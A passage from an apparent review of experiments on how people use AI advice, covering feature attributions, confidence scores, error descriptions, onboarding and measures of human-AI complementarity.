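| Wrong | Right | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| All cases | | 130 of 208 | 148 of 208 |

The first row shows relative self-reliance (RSR), and the second shows relative AI reliance (RAIR). With LIME, people switched to the AI's answer somewhat more often when the AI was right, but they also gave up more than half of their own right answers when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 62.5%, the same as the AI alone. With examples of similar people, they reached 71%, better than the AI alone or their own unaided 61%.

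The study is small. Because no group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, the study can't show how many right answers people would have given up after seeing the AI's answer alone.

The recordings suggest several reasons for the difference. Highlights in a biography drew people's eyes away from the rest of the text, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". People who had no strong view looked for problems in the attribution and usually accepted the AI's answer if they found none. On biographies, some people followed the AI even after deciding that the highlighted words were meaningless. Others rejected a correct answer because they disagreed with the exact weight of one feature.

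LIME's explanations did contain a useful sign that the AI might be wrong. When the features for and against an answer nearly balance, the AI has only a weak basis for that answer. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the features nearly balanced in 41 of the 78 cases where the AI was wrong and in only 23 of the 130 where it was right. But the participants rarely noticed, and they ended with the right answer in just nine of those 41 cases. The software could also have conveyed this balance with a confidence score.

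The AI's answers about the two similar people were a much clearer sign of error. It had been wrong about both only when its current answer was also wrong, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 cases. When the AI's current answer was wrong but it had been right about both similar people, participants gave the right answer in only 9 of 33 cases.

The similar people were shown with their true answers, which LIME never uses, so participants saw a small sample of the joint distribution of inputs and true answers. These examples were useful partly because they gave participants information about when the AI is right. They also taught participants about the person in the biography. One participant realized that the person was a teacher after noticing that the biography mentioned the same organization as a similar person's.

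### When the explanation itself is inaccurate

People may also fail to use attributions because the attributions are wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be before people can learn from it. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line's class depended on one peak or dip, hidden among random ones of similar size. Some participants saw a heatmap that covered this peak or dip exactly, while others saw one that the researchers had moved sideways so that it only partly overlapped the correct area.

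After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap between heatmap and true feature | Predictions that were right | Participants who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People learned almost nothing from heatmaps below some level of accuracy. At 70% overlap or less, nobody predicted more than 75% of the answers. The difference in results between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance. Making an explanation slightly more faithful may therefore not help its users.

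Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants performed close to chance. As in Rudin's husky example, the heatmaps showed which parts of the input the AI used but not what it detected there, and participants had to work out for themselves that peaks and dips mattered.

Baer and colleagues measured whether people could predict the AI, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. But people must understand an AI's reasons to compare them with their own knowledge, and most participants didn't understand them. Most of the other experiments here date from 2018 to 2024, and Baer and colleagues find the evidence is still mixed. Explanations increased reliance on wrong advice in some studies and reduced it in others.

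### The argument from verification

Fok and Weld argue that the results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify that the AI's answer is correct. Showing how the AI reached the answer matters much less. On this view, both approaches can fail a user, because neither a list of features nor an error rate shows whether a given patient is ill.

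Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI answers whether there is a way through and draws the path it found. Finding a path can take a long time, but anyone can check whether a drawn one crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science likewise have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with mazes like this, and Fok and Weld report that the highlighted paths helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of accepting the answer. If so, people often over-rely on AI to save effort, and designers can reduce over-reliance by making answers quicker to check.

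An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its answers. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI chooses among 1,000 labels for an image and is right only 10% of the time, while a person alone is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers, label the rest themselves, and be right 82% of the time.

Highlighted text can let a user check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the highlight settles the answer. If the AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reason is plausible, and the user has to read the rest of the review to find the error. Even a user who spots a bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch.

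Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed checking:

| Could users check the answer? | Results | Human and AI together beat either alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but perhaps without help from the explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The pattern has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. One of the five successes, an experiment with a trivia game, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies where people and AI together did not beat the AI alone. Four of the five successes used written passages or reasons, the fifth used the maze paths, and none used attributions like those from LIME or SHAP.

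The argument explains most of the results in this section. People can't use word highlights to determine whether a review is positive, a formula to confirm a price, or an overlay on bone to rule out pneumonia. The argument also fits the contrast between everyday objects and dog breeds, because people can check a label only if they know what the labeled object looks like.

Two results fit Fok and Weld's argument less well. The warning about an unusual apartment helped people correct the model, although it gave them no way to check the price. Seeing similar people with known incomes helped participants do better than the AI, although these examples couldn't prove what someone else earned. Fok and Weld could reply that checking is a matter of degree, and they accept that an explanation can help by making checking easier, even if the check is incomplete. But if any evidence about whether the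 AI is right counts as partial checking, an error rate counts too, and the argument no longer separates explanations that help from those that don't. The argument is more useful as narrower advice to show people a path, a passage or a part of an image that they can check faster than they could solve the problem.

That advice applies only where there is something to check. A radiologist can look again at a highlighted opacity, though a second look may not settle the diagnosis. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will be arrested within two years can't check it when deciding, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld acknowledge that no explanation can remove this kind of uncertainty.

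## What people do when shown how reliable the AI is

A judge can't check a prediction about the next two years, but can learn how often such predictions have come true. Researchers have tested whether people use such figures well, but only a few experiments have compared the figures directly with feature attributions.

### Confidence scores and SHAP bars

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) makes the most direct comparison. Online workers guessed whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. Beside each fact, they saw how many out of ten people who shared it earned that much. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each worker judged 40 more. They answered alone first, then saw the information the AI provided and chose between their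 own answer and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

Half of the workers also learned how confident the AI was, through a message that the model was "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked the model's probabilities against the true incomes and found them well calibrated. They also picked equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence, from barely above 50% to nearly 100%, so workers saw more doubtful cases than they would have in a random sample.

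Workers who saw the AI's confidence used it to decide when to rely on the AI. When the confidence was above 80%, they switched to the AI's answer much more often than workers who didn't see it. When it was below 60%, they seemed to switch slightly less often. Workers who didn't see the confidence relied on the AI about equally at every level. In some versions of the experiment, workers had to decide whether to hand a case over to the AI before seeing its answer, and those shown its confidence used it for that decision too.

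A second experiment replaced the number with SHAP bars, which showed how far each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers hoped that workers would notice when the bars nearly cancelled out, because that happens when the AI's confidence is low. But workers with SHAP bars switched to the AI's answer about as often when its confidence was low as when it was very high, just like workers who saw only the answer.

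Seeing the AI's confidence didn't significantly change the accuracy of workers' final answers, and seeing SHAP bars lowered it slightly, if at all. Workers alone were right about 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that knowing better when to trust the AI didn't help because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the workers.

These experiments were small. The first had 72 participants, nine in each of eight versions. For the explanation arm, the researchers recruited nine more people and compared them with 18 from the first experiment. The finding that people follow stated confidence is fairly secure, because it compares 36 people who saw the confidence number with 36 who didn't. The finding that SHAP bars had no effect is much weaker, since only a large effect would have shown up among nine people. It agrees with the think-aloud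 study of incomes and biographies, where participants rarely noticed that LIME's features for and against an answer nearly balanced.

### Numbers that persuade

In an earlier experiment, published in 2019, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. People did better when they saw a statement of the AI's accuracy, and also when they saw explanations such as highlighted words. But the AI was far more accurate than people on this task, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more. Zhang and colleagues separated the results for right and wrong advice, and found that every kind of information made people accept more of both.

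Like an attribution, an accuracy statement can fail by making people follow the AI more whether it is right or wrong. A single overall figure is the same for every review, so it doesn't help people tell when the AI is right.

More specific numbers can persuade people too. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 online participants to decide on 12 loan applications. An AI advised them whether to lend and was right on eight of the 12. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw how important each feature was to the model, and a third saw the model's predicted profit or loss in dollars for each choice.

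| Shown with the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Feature importance | 82% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Predicted profit or loss | 84% | 70.9% | 65.5% |

People who saw predicted profits followed more wrong advice. In this small pilot, that difference and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Predicted losses seemed to have the most influence. Participants shown a predicted loss followed the advice 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for those who saw the advice alone. The researchers had expected this, because people generally weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

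Predicted profit, though, is the model's own forecast, not a measure of how reliable the model is. When the model misjudges a borrower, the dollar figure repeats the mistake and makes it look precise. Nobody told participants how often such forecasts came true. The comparison also put attributions at a disadvantage, because the importance scores described the model as a whole. They were the same for all 12 applications, so they couldn't show what was unusual about any one of them.

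### One figure for the whole system

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues in which both the stated accuracy of an AI and the accuracy people observed affected their trust in it. The effect of the stated accuracy depended on how well people then saw the AI perform. Cabrera and colleagues add that people agreed with the AI only slightly less when it turned out to be less accurate than they had read.

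Two systems with the same overall accuracy can also seem different to their users. Inkpen and colleagues cite a test of two versions of a scheduling assistant, each right half the time. One version mostly avoided false alarms and the other mostly avoided misses. The kind of error affected how accurate people thought the assistant was and how willing they were to accept it. Inkpen and colleagues also cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed risk score was wrong. This suggests that experienced users don't accept every score they see.

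### Descriptions of where the AI fails

Zhang and colleagues suggested that designers should describe an AI's weak areas in addition to showing confidence scores. Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions on 225 online participants, with 25 people in each of nine groups. The three tasks were spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images into ten types, and sorting bird photographs into ten species. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the AI's answers along with descriptions of where it fails.

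The AI was simulated, which let the researchers fix its errors exactly. Each participant judged 30 cases:

| Kind of case | Example from the bird task | Number | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any of the ten species | 20 | 19 |
| Fairly hard for the AI | Cactus wrens and house wrens | 5 | 2 |
| Very hard for the AI | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | 5 | 1 |

In the review task, the hard cases were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the satellite task, the AI confused clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses. The descriptions appeared only on the ten hard cases and gave a short statement of how accurate the AI was, for example that it was 20% accurate on this type of review.

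Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the main results for reviews and birds:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On birds, people with descriptions did better than both people alone and the AI alone. On reviews, they did much better than people alone but worse than the AI. On satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help, and neither the AI nor the descriptions made a significant difference.

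These comparisons overstate the benefit of the descriptions. People with descriptions did significantly better than people with no AI in both tasks, but they didn't do significantly better overall than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. The second comparison isolates the effect of the descriptions. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

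The woodpeckers provide the clearest evidence that the descriptions helped. Most people could tell the two species apart without help, but those who saw the AI's answers, which were usually wrong for these birds, did significantly worse than people working alone. Adding the descriptions brought accuracy back up because participants then knew when to trust their own judgment.

On the reviews, participants failed to use information in the descriptions. Each review had only two possible answers, so they could have done the opposite of the AI's advice where it was usually wrong. A participant who followed the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the ten hard ones would have been right on 26 of the 30, or 87%. Participants with descriptions averaged 69%, and on the hard reviews they did no better than the other groups. Cabrera and colleagues think that people who couldn't judge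 a review themselves didn't know whether to override the AI, even when they knew it was probably wrong. Telling participants to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving them an error rate.

The descriptions also seemed to affect how participants handled cases without them. In all three tasks, participants tended to rely on the AI more for ordinary cases when they saw warnings on the hard ones. This was sensible, because the AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases. But it could be dangerous in practice if the developers missed a serious failure, since users might take the lack of a warning as a sign that the AI was right.

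The descriptions helped people gradually, with accuracy rising by about 0.6 percentage points per case on reviews and about 0.3 points per case on birds. Yet participants with descriptions didn't rate the AI as more or less trustworthy or helpful than participants without them, so a designer who only asked users for their opinions would have missed the benefit.

The researchers told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, but its accuracy on the cases in the experiment was 73%. They wanted to imitate a good AI with a few weak areas, but making hard cases as rare as they would be in reality would have made the task too long. People who weren't given descriptions had a misleading figure and nothing to correct it, so the experiment doesn't show how much descriptions would help people who were told the true accuracy.

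### Teaching people before they start

Designers can teach users about an AI's weak areas in advance instead of showing a warning on each case. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2022. They showed participants examples from regions of the data where a simulated AI was much worse or much better than people, and asked them to describe each region in their own words. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, report that only half of the participants described the regions accurately. The participants who did so performed significantly better than the others.

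The newer work tries to spare users this step by writing the descriptions for them. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers record how people answer when they work alone, and on which cases they use the AI's answer when they have it.
2. Software looks for groups of similar cases where changing people's habits would improve results the most. In nearly all the cases in a group, the better choice must be the same, either to use the AI or to ignore it.
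3. A language model describes each group in words. The software then finds cases that don't fit the description, and the language model revises it.
4. Users learn the resulting rules in a training session, which the researchers call onboarding.

Unlike error rates, these rules compare the AI with people. An AI that is right on 70% of a certain kind of image is worth following if people are right on 60%, and worth ignoring if they are right on 90%. Rules that aim to change users' habits also leave out failures that users already notice.

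Mozannar and colleagues tested onboarding on two tasks. When people looked for traffic lights in noisy images of roads with help from a real AI model, onboarding improved accuracy by 5.2%. It had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions from a widely used test of language models. Some people got no onboarding and instead saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on each question, which made them less accurate. Participants in all the experiments saw a card with the overall performance of people and of the AI, so the gain on traffic lights probably came from the rules taught in onboarding and not from the overall figures.

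Two tasks aren't enough to tell when onboarding works. The method also requires records of people's decisions with and without the AI, on cases with known answers that the AI hasn't been trained on. A hospital that wanted such rules would first need its doctors to read many X-rays without the AI.

Mozannar and colleagues also cite a simpler approach, which Ma and colleagues tried on the same kind of income task that Zhang and colleagues used. Ma and colleagues estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right, and showing both figures seems to have improved performance. A person who learns only that the AI is 60% sure still has to guess whether they could do better themselves.

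### What people learn from experience alone

Designers wouldn't need to describe an AI's error patterns if users could learn them by working with it. In Bansal's assembly-line game, workers learned when the AI erred if its errors followed a simple rule without exception, but struggled when it also made scattered errors. Inkpen and colleagues tested people who already knew their task. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's researchers by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in each vessel is flowing or has stalled.

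The players first worked without AI. They then judged 40 videos with advice from a simulated AI and learned the right answer after each one. Finally, they judged 40 more with advice but no feedback. Each player had one of three versions of the AI, which were all right on 75% of the videos but made different mistakes. Afterward, the researchers asked players whether the AI made more errors on stalled vessels, more on flowing vessels, or the same number on both.

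| Version of the AI | Right when it answered "stalled" | Right when it answered "flowing" | Players who identified its error pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 19 |
| Misses many stalls | 11 of 12 | 19 of 28 | 4 of 17 |
| Raises many false alarms | 19 of 28 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 16 |

With the two lopsided versions, nine of every ten mistakes were of the same kind, but only 9 of 33 players noticed. Whichever version they had, most players thought their AI made both kinds of error equally often. This was true of the balanced version, but the players who had it were probably no better at detecting a pattern. When asked whether they knew what types of errors the AI was making, 72% of players said no or weren't sure.

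The players got feedback on only ten of the AI's mistakes, while also concentrating on difficult videos. Longer practice might have taught them more, but many professionals, including radiologists, get less feedback than this.

Even the players' overall rating of the AI depended on whether they had feedback. After the stage with feedback, they rated its performance 2.45 out of 5 on average and their own 3.19. After the stage without feedback, they rated the AI 3.32 and themselves 3.06, although the AI's accuracy was 75% in both stages. The players may have judged the AI harshly while they could see each mistake, then more favorably once its mistakes were hidden.

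The AI still raised players' average accuracy from 66% to 73%, just below its own 75%. Players also rejected about two thirds of the wrong advice from the version that raised false alarms, but only about half of the wrong advice from the version that missed stalls. They could do this without having noticed the AI's error pattern, because they were already better at recognizing flowing vessels than stalled ones. People who reject an AI's wrong advice may therefore seem to understand its weaknesses when they are only relying on their own skill at the task.

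### Combining a probability with one's own judgement

People who receive a good probability may not use it well, although supporters of reliability information assume they can. The strongest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays. The probabilities didn't consistently improve the radiologists' diagnoses, because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the two as independent, although a radiologist and an AI looking at the same image respond to many of the same signs.

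The hospital with 1,000 X-rays shows why the second mistake matters. Before anyone looks at an image, the chance of disease is 20%, and a flag from the AI raises it to 70%. Suppose the doctor also thinks the image shows disease and is exactly as accurate as the AI. If their readings were independent, their agreement would raise the chance to about 95%. If they always responded to the same patch of lung in the same way, the doctor's reading would add nothing and the chance would stay at 70%. A doctor who assumes independence would then be far too confident whenever the AI agrees.

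Calibrating the AI doesn't solve this problem, because 70% is the right figure for someone who knows only that the AI flagged the image. The doctor needs to know how often patients are ill when both the doctor and the AI think they are. A hospital can count that only if it records what doctors thought before they saw the flag.

Some researchers would rather adjust the probability that users see. If people give an AI's probabilities too little weight, software could exaggerate them, displaying 90% when the true figure is 80%. Mozannar and colleagues object to a proposal of this kind because it deliberately misleads people about the AI's ability. Altered probabilities would also harm users who take them at face value. A doctor who follows up every patient with at least a 6% chance of disease would miss patients whose 6% risk was displayed as 3%.

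People also have trouble combining an AI's advice with how common a disease is. *Base-rate neglect* means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case, as physicians often do with positive mammograms. In a 2025 experiment, von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms. The researchers told them that colds are the most common disease in humans, influenza is common and dengue is very rare in Europe. Participants answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice.

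Each participant used two AIs. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other mostly on patients with dengue, so the second diagnosed dengue too often. Before seeing any advice, participants chose influenza about as often as a cold, which suggests some base-rate neglect, but they chose dengue less often. Advice from the unbalanced AI doubled their odds of choosing dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced AI. As they saw more cases, participants also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice, perhaps because they had learned the unbalanced AI's bias.

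The researchers had selected cases so that each AI was right on 30 of 60. An overall accuracy figure would have been identical for both, but participants treated them very differently:

| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With the unbalanced AI, participants kept more of their own right answers when the AI was wrong, but they rejected almost all of its right advice when they themselves were wrong. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed its bias towards dengue and stopped relying on it. The rejections may also partly reflect good use of the base rates in the researchers' description. Dengue was much more common among the imaginary patients than that description implied, so someone who took it seriously and refused to diagnose a rare disease would often have rejected right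 advice.

The experiment is only indirect evidence against reliability information, because participants saw the AI's diagnoses without any confidence or error rates. It does show that telling people in words how common each disease is (its base rate) doesn't protect them from an AI that ignores base rates. Designers can spare users from combining the base rate with the AI's diagnosis themselves by displaying the chance that a patient diagnosed with dengue really has it, calculated for the population in question. Von Felten and colleagues also suggest icon arrays, which are pictures of, say, 100 small figures with seven coloured in. Earlier studies found that these reduce base-rate neglect.

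### Results from many experiments together

Single experiments with nine or 25 people in a group can easily mislead, so pooling them helps. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

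The researchers then asked whether these averages differed when people saw an explanation or the AI's confidence. Positive numbers in this table mean people with AI did better than the baseline. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| What people saw | Results | Compared with the better of human and AI | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 |
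| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 |
| AI's confidence | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 |
| No stated confidence | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 |

Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. When people were shown the AI's confidence, the pair came closer to matching whichever of the two did better alone, but the ranges overlap so much that this could easily be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence and more to other factors, such as whether people or the AI do better alone, which mattered a great deal.

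That advice may go too far. The analysis compares different experiments, so the ones with explanations may also have had harder tasks or weaker AIs. It puts all confidence scores in one category, calibrated or not, and has no separate category for error rates by kind of case. Averages can also hide opposite effects, for example if explanations help where the AI is much better than people and do harm where it isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that such combinations matter, but had too few studies to test them.

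In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis of experiments with generative AI, by contrast, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They call this result exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in further ways. They report the link only for the gain over working alone. People could make that gain simply by agreeing with the AI more, so it isn't evidence that explanations helped them recognize wrong answers.

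## What the user knows that the AI does not

A user who knows when the AI is likely to be wrong still needs a better answer to replace the AI's. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of a difficult kind of image and a doctor working alone is right on 55%. The doctor should still follow the AI after learning how often it is wrong on these images. If the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes, choosing between them makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are why calibrated confidence didn't make their workers more accurate.

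A yes-or-no question is an exception if the AI is wrong more than half the time, because the user can then give the opposite answer. The X-ray AI is wrong that often on portable-scanner flags, but a weak spot is often just a kind of case where the AI is less accurate than usual.

### What the AI adds to a person's own answers

An AI's accuracy doesn't show how much it can help a particular person. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this with the *complementary information value*. For a person's decisions D and a signal V, such as the AI's output, it is

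R(D and V) − R(D),

where R is the average score of an ideal reader with that information. Any information that people use should affect their decisions, so R(D) measures how much they have already used. The human-complementary value that Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate is the same quantity with the features of the case as V.

Suppose a doctor reads the hospital's 1,000 X-rays without the AI and is exactly as accurate as it is, catching 160 of the 200 sick patients and wrongly flagging 70 healthy ones. If the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, their answers combine like this:

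| Doctor | AI | Images | Disease present | Best answer | Best answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 134 | 128 | Disease | 128 |
| Flag | Clear | 96 | 32 | No disease | 64 |
| Clear | Flag | 96 | 32 | No disease | 64 |
| Clear | Clear | 674 | 8 | No disease | 666 |

An ideal reader who sees only the doctor's answers accepts them all and is right on 890 of the 1,000 images. A reader who also sees the AI's answers diagnoses disease only when both flag it, and is right on 922. The AI's complementary information value is the difference in accuracy, 0.922 − 0.890 = 0.032. If the AI had flagged the same images as the doctor, this value would be zero, even though the AI would be just as accurate.

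The best way to combine the doctor's and the AI's answers depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If missing a disease is three times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should follow up whenever the chance of disease is above 25%. A third of the patients whom only one of them flags are ill, so in this case the doctor should follow up every flag from either.

An AI that is useless alone can be valuable alongside a doctor. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. On its own, a flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, too low to justify a risky treatment. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance.

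### How much of that value people achieve

The 2024 framework of Guo and colleagues, which introduced reliance loss and discrimination loss, compares people's results with two scores. The *rational baseline* comes from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever scores higher. The *rational benchmark* comes from an ideal reader who chooses between the two answers case by case. If that reader sees only the answers in the table, the baseline is 890 and the benchmark is 922, so working together can add at most 32 right answers to the baseline.

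The doctor and the AI disagree on 192 images. The ideal reader follows the AI on the 96 that only the doctor flags, and the doctor on the other 96. Suppose a real doctor follows the AI on 144 of the 192 and is right on 898 of the 1,000 images, 24 fewer than the ideal reader. Anyone who follows the AI that often can be right on at most 906. The doctor therefore loses 16 images by following the AI too often (the reliance loss) and 8 by following it on the wrong images (the discrimination loss). These losses are 50% and 25% of the possible gain.

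Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely higher than the AI's own score. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a similar reliance loss to those who saw heatmaps, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy conveys part of the joint distribution. The accuracy figure can't show which reviews the AI gets wrong, but it may help people disagree with the AI only on the reviews they feel surest about.

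In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school questions, people and AI together did better than either alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations didn't significantly reduce this. Telling these participants to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good.

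In the other experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered once before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right on a question that appears only once. Guo and colleagues' main estimates treat the recorded answers as the whole truth, which overstates how well the ideal reader would do. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. They also point out that discrimination loss can come from people misjudging their own accuracy, not only the AI's. Someone who does this needs to know how often people are right on the task.

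### When two can do better than one

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. If the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, there are two conditions:

- When the person overrides the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
- When the person switches to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong.

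Each right override adds one correct answer to the AI's solo score, and each wrong override removes one. Switching to the AI's answer changes the person's solo score in the same way. If the AI is more accurate than the person and right overrides outnumber wrong ones, the two together score higher than either would alone.

Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions on seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then decided:

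| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation on endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis on endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions on endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
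| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in the last three studies, where the clinicians were slightly better than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the AI was better and most overrides were wrong. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their own counts suggest the opposite problem, that clinicians rejected most of the good advice they needed. In those four studies, clinicians who were right at first kept their answer at least 84% of the time when the AI was wrong. Clinicians who were wrong at first switched at most 41% of the time when the AI was right.

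The two conditions don't help a doctor with the next patient, because checking them requires knowing the true outcomes. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make this objection to complementary performance in general. They would treat a record of complementary performance as evidence that a particular way of working with an AI is reliable. They add that a poor AI and an unskilled person can achieve it and still do badly.

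**Uncertainty about the AI.** A person who doesn't know how good the AI is may have to ignore it to be safe, even if it has something to add. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who estimates a number and can adjust the estimate after seeing an AI's. If the person knows the joint distribution of both estimates and the truth, any new information in the AI's estimate helps. Otherwise, in their basic model, the person can be sure of improving only if

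γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise).

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative, and the AI only has to be somewhat informative. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the AI has to be more informative or the person less accurate.

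Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to make similar errors. They compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments.

They then tried prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's. The correlation between the two sets of errors was negative in only one case, at −0.34, when the prompt asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. That prompt made the model's own forecasts less accurate than any other version's, but combining them with the human forecasts helped the most, giving about 6% less squared error than the best use of the human forecasts alone.

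People can also make worse judgments with an AI's advice if they treat it as independent of what they already know, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did. Suppose a doctor averages four equally noisy blood pressure readings, and an AI reports one of the same four. The doctor should ignore the AI's report. Treating it as a fifth reading gives one of the four double weight, which raises the expected squared error by 12%.

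Amin and colleagues define the *overlap* between a person and an AI as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, people who ignore a moderate overlap do worse with a weak AI than without it, and benefit only once the AI is good enough. If the overlap is large, either the person or the AI should always decide alone. The model also implies that, as the AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person who keeps ignoring the overlap.

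### Attributing the value of an output

Feature attributions could take account of what people already know. SHAP divides the AI's output among the features. Guo, Wu and colleagues propose *ILIV-SHAP*, which divides the value that the output adds to a person's own decision. ILIV stands for instance-level information value, meaning the value of one particular output. The method has four steps:

1. **Collect past cases.** Researchers record people's decisions without the AI, the AI's outputs and the true outcomes.
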